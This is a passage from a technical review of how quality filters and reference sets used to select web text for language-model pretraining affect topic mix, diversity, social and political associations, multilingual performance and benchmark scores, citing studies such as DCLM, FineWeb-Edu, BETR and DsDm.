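The Wikipedia rows are the most informative because the articles share an encyclopedic style and differ mainly in subject. Training on FineWeb-Edu made models better at predicting articles on mathematics and worse at predicting articles on entertainment, a topic skew that style can't explain. Models trained on the two corpora predicted Wikipedia as a whole about equally well. An encyclopedic style raised a page's score in the rewriting tests, but favoring that style evidently doesn't make models better at predicting Wikipedia in general.

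Both groups of tweets became much harder to predict. Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.3 for the tweets labelled African American, which were already harder to predict, and almost doubled for the others. Penedo and colleagues did not remove test text that also occurs in the training data, so some values may be low because of this overlap.

### Setting the mix directly

Developers can also choose the mix themselves. Wettig and colleagues used a method called RegMix to search for good mixes. For each set of categories, they trained 512 tiny models on random mixes, fitted a regression to predict a model's benchmark loss from its mix, and looked for the mix with the lowest predicted loss. They capped each category at 6.5 times its natural share so that the pool would not run out of pages.

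The best mix depended heavily on the benchmark. For MMLU, the search raised science and technology from 4% of the text to 26%. For HellaSwag, a test about everyday scenes, it lowered that share to 2%, raised Home & Hobbies from 6% to 17%, and raised tutorials from 4% to 20%. Both quality filters cut Home & Hobbies by half or more. Its pages are good training data for HellaSwag but bad for MMLU, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale of quality.

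A compromise mix for both benchmarks, filled with random pages, averaged 54.6, slightly above FineWeb-Edu's filter at 54.2. The best results came from using the mix to set quotas and a quality filter to select pages within each quota. This raised FineWeb-Edu's average to 56.2 and DCLM's from 55.1 to 56.1. FineWeb-Edu's HellaSwag score rose from 56.0, which was below the unfiltered pool's 57.5, to 62.5.

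The search used the training and validation questions of MMLU and HellaSwag, so the mix had an advantage on those two. On the other seven benchmarks, the quotas raised FineWeb-Edu's average from 56.8 to 58.4 and DCLM's from 57.6 to 58.3. Most of FineWeb-Edu's gain therefore carries over to benchmarks that the search did not target, but DCLM's gain on them is small. Wettig and colleagues caution that the predicted mixes are sensitive to noise and may not suit larger models.

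### What diversity means

Diversity, which critics often say quality filters reduce, refers to several quantities, and a filter can lower one while raising another.

The most common is spread over topics. If topic $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the corpus, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k,$$

and $2^H$ is the effective number of topics, meaning the number of equally common topics that would have the same entropy. A corpus divided evenly among 24 topics has an effective number of 24, and one in which a single topic dominates has an effective number close to 1. The same formula works for formats.

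Other studies measure spread in an embedding space, where a model has turned each text into a vector $v$. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) lists three ways to do this. One is the average similarity between pairs of selected texts. Another, called facility location, measures how well the selection $S$ covers the full pool $P$. In its usual form it adds up the similarity between each pool text and the selected text closest to it:

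$$F(S)=\sum_{i\in P}\max_{j\in S}\operatorname{sim}(v_i,v_j).$$

The last measure is the degree of dimensional collapse, where a few directions account for most of the differences between vectors. These measures can give conflicting results. For example, a selection of two tight clusters that are far apart looks diverse because its average similarity is low, but it covers the pool badly.

Researchers can also count distinct words or word sequences, or the number of websites the text comes from.

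### Whether variety falls after filtering

In *CuraWeb*, a paper presenting their own corpus, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan measured topic spread and vocabulary. They built the corpus with a sampling method meant to preserve variety. For the topic measurements, they sorted 50 million documents from each of several corpora into 26 broad topics and 105 narrow ones. The table converts their entropies into effective numbers and adds values calculated from Wettig and colleagues' shares.

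| Measure | Study | Before the classifier, or raw crawl | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics, out of 24 | Wettig and colleagues | 21 | 15 | 19 |
| Effective number of formats, out of 24 | Wettig and colleagues | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Effective number of broad topics, out of 26 | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 22 | 13 | 20 |
| Effective number of narrow topics, out of 105 | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 60 | 45 | 70 |
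| Distinct n-grams in 50 million documents | Li, Zhou and colleagues | Not reported | 3.2 million | 4.7 million |

FineWeb-Edu is narrower than unfiltered text by every measure that has a baseline, while DCLM is narrower by only some. DCLM's filter slightly reduced the spread over broad topics and narrowed the range of formats more than FineWeb-Edu's did. But DCLM's documents were spread more evenly over the 105 narrow topics than Common Crawl's. A raw crawl may contain so many commercial pages of a few narrow kinds that removing them makes the distribution more even.

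The *CuraWeb* comparison is weaker evidence about filters because the corpora also differ in their crawl snapshots and deduplication. DCLM has marginally higher topic entropy than CuraWeb (4.31 bits against 4.30), and Nemotron-CC has 4.38 bits, so the comparison gives less support than *CuraWeb* suggests to the claim that pipelines such as DCLM's inevitably narrow diversity. Topic spread also did not predict benchmark results very well. Nemotron-CC had the most even topic spread of the finished corpora, but models trained on it had lower average scores than models trained on CuraWeb or DCLM.

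Li, Zhou and colleagues measured topic entropy after each stage of their own pipeline, which allows a direct before-and-after comparison. Entropy stayed between 4.42 and 4.43 bits through rule-based filtering, a classifier for garbled or incomplete text, and two rounds of deduplication. It fell to 4.33 when they removed pages with low scores for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning, and to 4.30 after the final sampling. In this pipeline, filtering for valuable content slightly reduced topic variety, while filtering for well-formed text barely changed it.

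Vocabulary counts can mislead because longer texts contain more distinct words. *Recycling the Web* (2025) counted distinct word pairs in equal numbers of original and machine-rewritten pages, but warned that document length could still distort the comparison. CuraWeb's final sampling favoured long documents, so the number of distinct n-grams rose by 8% while their ratio to all n-grams fell by more than a third. A reader could report either figure as the change in diversity. FineWeb-Edu's low count is safer evidence of lower diversity, because its sample contained only 4% fewer n-grams in total than DCLM's but 32% fewer distinct ones.

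The clearest result on embedding spaces comes from Fan and colleagues, who found that the texts DSIR ranked highest fell within a narrow band. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that quality filtering can similarly narrow the range of domains, with code affected most.

Diversity measures based on embeddings may miss the loss of a format. When Wettig and colleagues grouped their pool by embeddings, the groups matched their topic labels far better than their format labels (normalised mutual information of 0.46 and 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match). Using 576 groups instead of 24 made little difference. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that researchers have mainly applied such measures to diversity of meaning, and its own test on natural text uses Wikipedia topics as a stand-in for meaning.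 These measures might therefore show little loss of diversity if a filter removed every comment section but kept the balance of topics.

None of these studies counted websites after filtering. Wettig and colleagues counted them beforehand and found 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million smaller ones. A filter could remove most of those small sites without changing any topic's share.

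A loss of variety is also different from a loss of volume. FineWeb-Edu's filter quadrupled history's share of the text but cut the amount of history text from about 4.5 billion tokens to 2.7 billion, because it discarded 85% of the pool. Text on fashion and beauty fell from 4.8 billion tokens to 0.1 billion. For a model trained on only 30 billion tokens, the lost volume makes no difference. Only the mix changes, so the model trains on four times as much history text as it would with a random sample. In a much longer training run, the lost volume would matter too, even for favoured topics.

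### Gender and religion terms

Changes in the mix also affect which words appear together. Penedo and colleagues examined this in samples of 10 billion tokens from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. For terms such as "woman" or "christian", they listed the words that were unusually prominent in documents containing the term, compared with documents containing the other terms in the same group.

In FineWeb, words such as "love", "dating" and "family" stood out in documents containing "woman", while "god", "police" and "good" stood out in those containing "man". In FineWeb-Edu, words including "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother" and "children" stood out in documents containing "woman". "God" was still prominent in those containing "man", while "war", "great" and "king" were more weakly associated with them.

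In FineWeb, several religion terms were associated with dating sites. "Dating" and "singles" were among the most prominent words in documents mentioning "jewish" or "christian", and "dating" was also prominent in those mentioning "muslim" but nearly absent from those mentioning "atheist". Penedo and colleagues describe the associations in FineWeb-Edu as less tied to intimacy and closer to what would be expected of educational text on history and health. Their detailed word lists for religion cover only FineWeb, so the size of the change for religion terms is unknown.

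FineWeb-Edu's filter cut Social Life, the topic that includes relationships, from 4.8% of the text to 1.3%, and greatly raised the shares of health and history. These shifts could explain the new word lists without any preference about women or religion. Women now appear mostly alongside illness and childbearing, and men alongside war and monarchy; whether this is an improvement is a matter of judgement. The method also counts words regardless of context, so it can't distinguish a page that repeats a stereotype from one that discusses it.

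### How a viewpoint could enter

Political viewpoint is harder to measure than topic, and a filter could alter it in three ways.

One way a reference set could affect the viewpoints in a filtered corpus is through the outlets it includes. A classifier trained on OpenWebText, for example, may come to favour the vocabulary of its many news articles. This effect looks weaker for newer filters, since the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters both reduced the share of news articles. But both also increased the share of non-fiction writing, which in WebOrganizer's categories includes editorials and long journalistic essays. Opinion is more likely to appear there than in news reports.

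Favouring certain topics can also shift a corpus's political balance, because people with different politics write about different things. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) looked at a recent part of FineWeb and grouped websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their pages. Word pairs that were unusually common on the most left-leaning sites included "climate" with "change", "women" with "rights" and "grants" with "NIH", the US health research agency. On the most right-leaning sites they included "Jesus" with "God", "pro" with "life" and "supreme" with "court". A filter that favours science may therefore select more left-leaning text, and one that favours religion may select more right-leaning text. FineWeb-Edu's filter favours both, so its net political effect isn't obvious.

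A filter's preference for certain styles could change the balance of viewpoints even within a topic. Suppose supporters of a tax mostly publish policy briefs and its opponents mostly write in comment sections. FineWeb-Edu's filter, which halves the share of comment sections, would then keep a larger share of the supporters' arguments than of the opponents'. DCLM's filter might do the opposite. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed that rewording alone can raise a page's score above the threshold, which makes this effect plausible, but they did not test political arguments.

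The school newspaper audit found lower scores in Republican-voting counties, but its results don't show which of these routes led to them. The audit also didn't measure the opinions in the articles.

### Political leaning in open corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurement of political content. They sampled 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of four pre-training corpora and had two language models label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only 4.5% to 6.2% of the documents were labelled left- or right-leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all four corpora, by 2.55 to 1 in the Pile, 2.27 to 1 in RefinedWeb, 1.77 to 1 in Dolma 3 and 1.66 to 1 in Dolmino 3, a smaller and more heavily filtered corpus used late in training.

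The labels are good but imprecise. On a test set of American news articles, the two models together found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the true lean could be stronger than measured. They also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral articles. The error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because so few pages received a label. Even so, mislabeled neutral pages could make up a good part of that 5%, and the ratio would then partly reflect whether the models more often mislabeled neutral pages as left or as right.

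Ceron and colleagues therefore checked the result by counting documents from known news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the politically labelled documents from those outlets, depending on the corpus. This check is not fully independent, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) are left-leaning. A corpus that drew equally on every outlet would give almost the same figure.

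They also measured stances on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and environmental protection. All four corpora leaned the same way on every issue, and the strength of their stances correlated at 0.96 on average. They infer that filtering has only a limited effect on political orientation. The similarity is consistent with that, but because none of the four is raw web text, it could also reflect a shift they all share. Their data show that a corpus can lean left without a similarity filter. RefinedWeb's developers used fixed rules instead of a classifier, and it leans further left than Dolma 3.

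Within a model family, the more filtered corpus does not consistently lean further left or right than the less filtered one. Dolmino, which is more filtered than Dolma, leans slightly less to the left in the OLMo 3 data but more to the left in the OLMo 2 data, where its left-to-right ratio is 3.1 to 1, compared with 2.8 to 1 for Dolma. Dolmino also contains different sources, so neither difference can be attributed to filtering.

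The leaning of a corpus probably affects the model. Across the eight issues, the stances in the training documents and those of the models had an average correlation of 0.88. But the individual correlations are uncertain because there are only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues say they are not evidence of causation.

To attribute a leaning to a filter, researchers need to compare the same corpus before and after filtering. Wettig and colleagues do this for topic and format, Penedo and colleagues for topic and word associations, and Li, Zhou and colleagues for the spread of topics in their own pipeline. The political studies here measure only finished corpora, or in the case of *Web Crawler Restrictions* a single corpus divided by audience, so their results combine the filter's effect with the leaning of the web itself. The pool can also lean to one side before any filter runs if the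 owners of sites on the other side of politics block crawlers more often.

The missing comparison would be fairly easy to make, because FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are both public. Researchers could use Ceron and colleagues' method to label a sample of each, plus a third sample drawn at random from FineWeb but matched to FineWeb-Edu's topics. Any difference between the FineWeb sample and the matched sample would be due to topic. Any further difference between the matched sample and FineWeb-Edu would suggest an effect of style, outlets or the arguments themselves. If political pages were about as common as in RefinedWeb, 200,000 documents per sample would be enough to detect a change of about a tenth in the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning pages.

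## Training experiments that vary the reference set

Measuring a filtered corpus shows what the filter kept, but not how that affects a model trained on it. To test the effect, researchers train several models on text from the same pool and change only the filter's reference set. These experiments are expensive, so few exist, and the largest models in them have about 7 billion parameters.

### The 2024 result that set current practice

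The best-known comparison comes from the DCLM project. Li and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on each of four sets of positive examples: Wikipedia, OpenWebText2, a GPT-3-style mix of Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, and their own combination of OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 posts. The negative examples came from the same rule-filtered pool each time. The team kept the 10% of documents that each classifier scored highest, then trained a separate 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens from each selection. For the OpenHermes and ELI5 set, they also tried keeping two larger percentages of documents.

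In the table, Core is the average score on 22 tasks from the DCLM suite that give steady results even for small models, and Extended is the average on all 53 tasks in the suite. Both are scaled so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means a perfect score. MMLU is plain accuracy, and random guessing scores about 25%.

| Positive examples | Keep rate | Core | MMLU | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
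| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| GPT-3-like mix | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |

OpenHermes and ELI5 beat the next best set by 3.5 points on Core and the worst by 6.3. Doubling the keep rate cost 2.3 points, less than any change of reference set. The older sets did surprisingly badly. A model of the same size trained on the rule-filtered RefinedWeb corpus scored 36.9 on Core, above the Wikipedia and OpenWebText2 filters. (RefinedWeb is not quite the pool that the filters drew on, so a difference of a point or so may not mean much.)

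The advantage is also visible only on the Core tasks. Extended includes those tasks, so the average on the other 31 can be calculated from the two columns, and it lies between 7.3 and 7.6 for all four reference sets. Many of these 31 tasks are probably too hard for a model of this size, so a gap might appear with more training. Li and colleagues add that they could not sufficiently explore variation between runs.

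Even so, Nemotron-CC and OLMo 2 built on DCLM's work, and later papers on data selection use its classifier as the baseline.

### Older reference sets against random selection

In *DSDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) tested whether similarity to a conventional reference set helps. Their reference set was a mix of Wikipedia, books and an open copy of WebText. They selected text from C4 with a GPT-3-style classifier, with DSIR and at random, and trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on each selection.

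They also proposed a method of their own, DsDm, which ignores similarity and estimates how much each text lowers a model's loss on chosen tasks. For a test example $x$ and a training set $S$, it approximates the loss as a sum of separate contributions,

$$\hat{L}_x(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\theta_{x,i},$$

where $\theta_{x,i}$ is the estimated effect of including text $i$. The team estimated these effects from the gradients of four small models, averaged them over the test examples, and kept the texts with the lowest values. The formula assumes that a text has the same effect whatever else is in the training set, which can't be quite true. As targets they used SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), Jeopardy quiz questions, and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage from a novel.

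The table averages their results for 1.3-billion-parameter models on 15 other benchmarks, three in each category.

| Category | Random | Classifier | DSIR | DsDm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.8 | 55.8 | 54.9 | 54.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.2 | 59.4 | 62.7 | 60.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 27.1 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 33.0 |
| Symbolic problems | 9.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| World knowledge | 29.7 | 31.8 | 26.9 | 34.3 |
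| All 15 benchmarks | 36.3 | 35.6 | 35.2 | 38.3 |

Neither similarity method beat random selection overall. Most of the loss came from symbolic problems, such as closing a sequence of brackets, where DSIR's score fell from 13.5 to 1.0. Without that category, DSIR matched random selection and the classifier beat it by half a point. One would expect this loss on symbolic problems with a reference set of encyclopedia articles and news, which contain few strings of symbols. DsDm's average score matched that of a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on randomly selected text with twice the compute.

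The texts that DsDm chose for SQuAD did not look good. One was a clumsy advertisement for leather sofas and another a dictionary entry for "adventurer" followed by nonsensical example sentences. The classifier and DSIR chose passages on medieval churches and Soviet government. These look much more like SQuAD's Wikipedia excerpts but helped less. When Engstrom and colleagues gave these two similarity methods DsDm's three target tasks as their reference set, neither beat random selection on the 15 benchmarks.

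### Benchmark questions as the reference set

Nobody has found a reference set that is best for everything. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on text selected from RedPajama-V2 with different reference sets, then tested them on science exams, MMLU and a test of judging chatbot answers. OpenHermes with ELI5 worked well across the tasks, which supports DCLM's result, while KnowledgePile, a collection of scientific papers and blogs, worked well for the science exams. The best reference set for ARC-Easy was its own questions. The scores were noisy, so small differences between sets mean little.

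*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general method called BETR. An embedding model converts benchmark questions and 10 million web documents into vectors. BETR ranks the documents by their similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank. A fastText classifier trained to recognise the top tenth then scores the rest of the pool. The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets, and where possible the team removed documents that overlapped with the test questions.

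The team could decide what a model was good at by choosing which benchmark to target. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on about 140 billion tokens each. Each row of the table lists the targeted benchmark, and the columns give the accuracy on four tests, including TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

| Target | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 50.8 | 74.1 | 25.3 |
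| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 61.5 | 82.0 | 15.6 |
| PIQA | 27.0 | 60.5 | 82.6 | 17.3 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 50.4 | 75.1 | 48.8 |
| All ten benchmarks | 48.9 | 59.9 | 81.3 | 40.4 |

Each model did best on the benchmark its training data was chosen to resemble. The model trained on text resembling HellaSwag's everyday scenes did little better than guessing on MMLU, while the one trained on text resembling MMLU lost more than ten points on HellaSwag. These effects are large for models that differ only in which tenth of the same web corpus they were trained on.

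Mizrahi and colleagues then replaced the benchmark questions in their method with conventional reference sets. Without any filter, the average score over the ten benchmarks was 56.0. Wikipedia gave 55.9, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 56.3, research papers 52.6 and computer code 52.3. OpenHermes with ELI5 gave 60.2. The Wikipedia score is consistent with the finding in DCLM and DsDm that resemblance to Wikipedia brings little or no benefit by itself.

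The best conventional set, at 60.4, was DM Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated school maths problems with answers. The question-and-answer form alone does not seem to explain this score, since Stack Exchange has the same form and gained almost nothing. The problems are not examples of good prose, but a reference set may still pick out useful web pages that do not noticeably resemble it. Even the documents that BETR ranked highest had only a moderate similarity to the benchmark questions, about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is identical.

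### Reference sets in other languages

OpenHermes and ELI5 are in English, so developers working in other languages have had to find substitutes. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, compared several for Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish. They trained a classifier for each reference set in each language, then trained one-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of the selected text. The filters kept 10% of the documents in Chinese, German and French, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, which have less text.

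| Reference set | Contents | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All five combined | | 2.52 |
| Aya Collection | Machine-generated instructions and answers | 2.91 |
| Aya Dataset | Instructions and answers by people | 3.17 |
| Multilingual MMLU | Professionally translated exam questions | 3.57 |
| No classifier | | 4.09 |
| OpenAssistant-2 | Chatbot conversations | 4.53 |
| INCLUDE | Exam questions from many countries | 5.42 |

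Classifiers built from two of the sets gave worse results than using no classifier. Size is probably one reason, since OpenAssistant-2 supplied fewer than 2,000 examples per language. INCLUDE is also small, and its German part consists mostly of driving test questions, which makes it a narrow reference for German text. The Aya Collection did better than the smaller set written by people, although nobody had checked the collection's quality.

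Even when the reference set is fixed, the examples drawn from it can affect the result. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, repeated this kind of filtering with a new random draw of examples from the same sources. For French, they also retrained the model on the original data with a different random seed. The models had a billion parameters and were trained on 103 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

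| Language | No classifier | Original draw | New draw | Original draw, new training seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.54 | 40.89 | 40.13 | 40.58 |
| Spanish | 36.35 | 37.53 | 38.36 | |
| Chinese | 40.24 | 41.90 | 41.78 | |
| Arabic | 37.11 | 37.08 | 37.34 | |

In French, redrawing the reference examples changed the average score by 0.8 points, more than half of the filter's gain, while a new training seed changed it by 0.3. Turki and colleagues conclude that the choice of examples matters more than the randomness of training.

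The French results are weak evidence that the draw matters. Almost all of the drop comes from one of the eight benchmarks, XWinograd, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy there fell from 65.06% to 59.04%, but the French XWinograd scores are all multiples of 1/83, so the fall amounts to about five questions. On the other seven benchmarks, the three filtered models' averages differ by at most 0.02 points. The Spanish result is better evidence because scores improved on five of the seven benchmarks, some by two points, but there is no Spanish run with a new training seed for comparison. The new draw also replaced the negative examples, so even a reliable difference could not be attributed to the reference set alone.

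The table shows that many comparisons of filters can prove little, because a difference of under a point between two classifiers, each trained once, could easily disappear with another draw.

The same caution applies to the study's most surprising result. A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic examples selected French text that gave an average score of 41.51, slightly higher than the text selected by the classifier trained on French. Turki and colleagues say they can't tell whether good text has something in common across languages or the classifier recognises the layout of encyclopedia pages and instruction templates, which looks similar in any language.

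### Traits that reappear in generated text

Benchmark scores don't measure how a model writes. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) examined whether a corpus leaves recognisable traits in the output of models trained on it. It is a later version of the paper with the rewriting experiment on C4 and FineWeb.

They first trained a classifier with 160 million parameters to identify which corpus a text came from. They used seven corpora made from Common Crawl, three to five at a time. Accuracy was 75% on C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, where guessing would give 33%, and 61% with five corpora, where guessing would give 20%. DCLM's corpus and FineWeb-Edu were the easiest to recognise. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 94% in groups of three that included both. People did much worse, with 63% accuracy on C4 and FineWeb,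 but that figure comes from only two researchers and 100 texts.

Next they took three existing models, each trained on only one corpus: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM's corpus, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu. They generated 8,192 texts from each model, starting each text from a single token. The classifier, trained only on the original corpora, assigned 89.15% of the generated texts to the right corpus. Its accuracy on real texts from the same three corpora was 89.76%, so the models reproduced almost everything the classifier relied on.

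The traits reach the model, but not all of them come from a reference set. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb were not filtered with a quality classifier based on a reference set, yet the small model could still tell them apart. DCLM's text extractor often puts blank lines between sentences, which is enough to identify many of its texts. Wettig and colleagues also found that the datasets differ in topic. Isolating the reference set's effect would require running the same test on models like those in DCLM's ablation, whose training data came from the same extractor and pool.

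### Gains for the same compute

These filters greatly reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given accuracy. Researchers express the saving as a compute multiplier. A filter with a multiplier of 2 reaches the same accuracy with half the computation. Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models to estimate such multipliers. On DCLM's pool, BETR had a multiplier of 4.7 over no classifier and 1.8 over DCLM's classifier, which implies that DCLM's classifier had a multiplier of about 2.6 over no classifier. The same calculation gives DCLM's classifier a multiplier of 1.9 on a second pool, Nemotron-CC.

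DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with less than a sixth of the training compute. In Chinese, German and French, Messmer and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered text needed about 20 billion tokens to match the accuracy of one trained on 119 billion unfiltered tokens. A developer who gave up such a filter for the sake of fairness would have to spend several times as much on training to get the same scores, or accept a worse model.

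The gains seem to depend on having more web text than there is compute to train on. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the opposite case, where compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They trained models for many passes on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Nearly three quarters of the unfiltered sample would have failed a filter for English. With little compute it was the worst choice, but for models of 330 million parameters or more it became the best after enough training, ahead of DCLM's full pipeline. They tested how well the models predicted C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of machine-written texts, none of which resembles raw crawl.

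Filters are still useful. DCLM's pipeline kept 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, which is so little text that any model would start to memorise it. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text could overtake rule-filtered text at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about nine million times the compute used to train DCLM's largest model. At smaller scales, strict filters can still give better results when text is limited. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that, for German, several passes over a small filtered corpus consistently beat a single pass over a larger, less filtered one.

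Mohri and colleagues' result bears on the question of bias because it shows that the text filters discard has some value for training. Larger models even improved when the team added web documents with their words in random order, because such documents still preserve which words occur together. A readable page about home repairs that a filter discards must be more useful than a scrambled document.

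### Whether the benchmarks resemble the reference sets

All these gains were measured on benchmarks, and critics can object that the argument is circular. OpenHermes has the same question-and-answer form as most benchmarks. If developers choose reference sets by benchmark score, they will end up with sets that resemble benchmarks, and the higher scores will show only that this resemblance raises scores.

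Nait Saada and colleagues mapped documents by their embeddings and found that the text selected by several filters moved closer to the benchmarks as the filters kept less of the pool, but did not move closer to the reference sets in the same way. With KnowledgePile or OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on very strictly filtered data predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the whole pool.

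To see why, the team divided KnowledgePile into tenths by the classifier's scores. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The higher-scoring tenths also tended to be closer to ARC-Easy, a set of science exam questions. As in the comparison with CRISP, the classifier favours one part of the reference set.

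The results for individual benchmarks support the same conclusion. Mizrahi and colleagues compared DCLM's classifier with no classifier for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The classifier raised the average over ten benchmarks from 63.3 to 64.8. Scores rose by an average of 4.1 points on the four multiple-choice tests of science or academic knowledge, including a rise from 54.6 to 63.1 on MMLU, and fell by an average of 0.2 on the other six benchmarks. (On the Nemotron-CC pool, the same two groups gained 2.5 and 0.3 points.) Those six still had room to improve, since BETR raised scores on all of them when it targeted all ten benchmarks. On HellaSwag, for example, the score was 60.5 without a classifier, 60.4 with DCLM's and 63.1 with BETR.

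One version of the objection is that the filters' gains come from leaked test questions. Li and colleagues removed the passages of their corpus that matched MMLU or HellaSwag questions and retrained the model, and both scores rose slightly. Messmer and colleagues removed every document that shared 13 consecutive words with an English benchmark. Their filtered model then lost 1.8 points on MMLU, and its TriviaQA score, already low, fell by more than half, but its average rank was still better than the unfiltered model's. Copied questions therefore can't account for most of the gain, though neither check would catch paraphrased ones.

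A better defence is that the gains carry over to benchmarks the filter did not target. Mizrahi and colleagues built a second version of BETR that targeted 39 other benchmarks and tested it on the original ten, where it scored 65.0, slightly more than DCLM's classifier. So selecting text that resembles some benchmarks helps on others, which would be surprising if the filter only picked up the quirks of its targets.

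Targeting the original ten benchmarks did not transfer as well. That version of BETR came first on the ten with 66.5, but on the 39 others it scored 44.2, behind both the version aimed at them (46.4) and DCLM's classifier (46.3). Mizrahi and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. DCLM's strong result on the 39 is weaker evidence of general ability than it seems, because these benchmarks were not really new to DCLM. They come from its own suite, which Li and colleagues used to choose their recipe.

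The objection is therefore right about what the scores measure, but that doesn't make the gains unreal. People want models that answer questions, and a filter that makes models better at this for less money is useful. But the scores don't show that the filter has found the best text in general. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments, changing the mix of topics and formats produced part of the gain by itself, which supports the same conclusion.

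### Dialect, informal text, fiction and local knowledge

If the circularity objection is right, a filter's harms should appear in abilities that benchmarks don't measure. A few experiments provide some evidence about these abilities, though most were not designed to test them.

There is very little evidence on dialect. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity in trained models and found that it more than doubled for tweets labelled African American after training on FineWeb-Edu, but they compared one filter with no filter and measured only prediction. Deas and colleagues tested only the filters and trained no models on the text the filters kept. None of the experiments that swapped the reference set tested whether the models understood a dialect less well.

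Results on informal text are mixed. Mansour and Heckel trained small models on each of their corpora and measured perplexity on Paloma, a collection that includes tweets, Reddit posts, code and academic writing. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity of 66.3, compared with 54.3 for FineWeb. The one trained on DCLM's corpus had 42.2, the lowest for any single corpus and better than RefinedWeb's 47.6. DCLM's reference set, half of which is Reddit posts, may have helped. The blank lines that DCLM's extractor keeps may also have helped, since code and forum posts are full of line breaks. One perplexity figure for the whole collection isn't enough to separate the two effects.

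Two tests use fiction, and both only require the model to supply a missing word. On LAMBADA, which uses passages from novels, DCLM's classifier raised accuracy slightly on both of Mizrahi and colleagues' pools, from 74.3 to 75.0 on the first. The high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, which relies partly on educational grades, scored 69.7, below the unfiltered pool's 71.5. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, the reference set included books. With that set, DSIR raised the score on a test based on children's books from 86.4 to 92.4, but the classifier lowered it to 85.1, so the method evidently matters as much as the books do. None of these studies tested story writing, which is a very different task from guessing a word.

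Local knowledge is the hardest to judge, because tests outside English are often translations of English ones. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, for instance, reports that filtering clearly improved scores on Romanian versions of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, but a model could do well on all three even if it could answer few questions about Romania. INCLUDE is an exception, since its questions come from real exams and cover regional knowledge. In Turki and colleagues' runs, the standard filter raised INCLUDE scores by 2 to 3 points in French and Spanish and by half a point in Chinese, but lowered them by 3 points in Arabic. However, INCLUDE was also part of that filter's reference set, so it isn't an independent check.

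One of the study's own examples suggests that such tests can miss knowledge lost through filtering. Turki and colleagues tried to sharpen their classifier with negative examples that were fluent but, in their view, of little use. One that they describe as a perfect specimen is a flawlessly written French page about a school, with its enrolment figures and its newspaper collections from 2008 to 2012. French scores rose by 0.8 points with these negatives. A model trained without such pages would probably score no lower on the eight French benchmarks, even if it learned less about the town.

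## Filters that use no reference set

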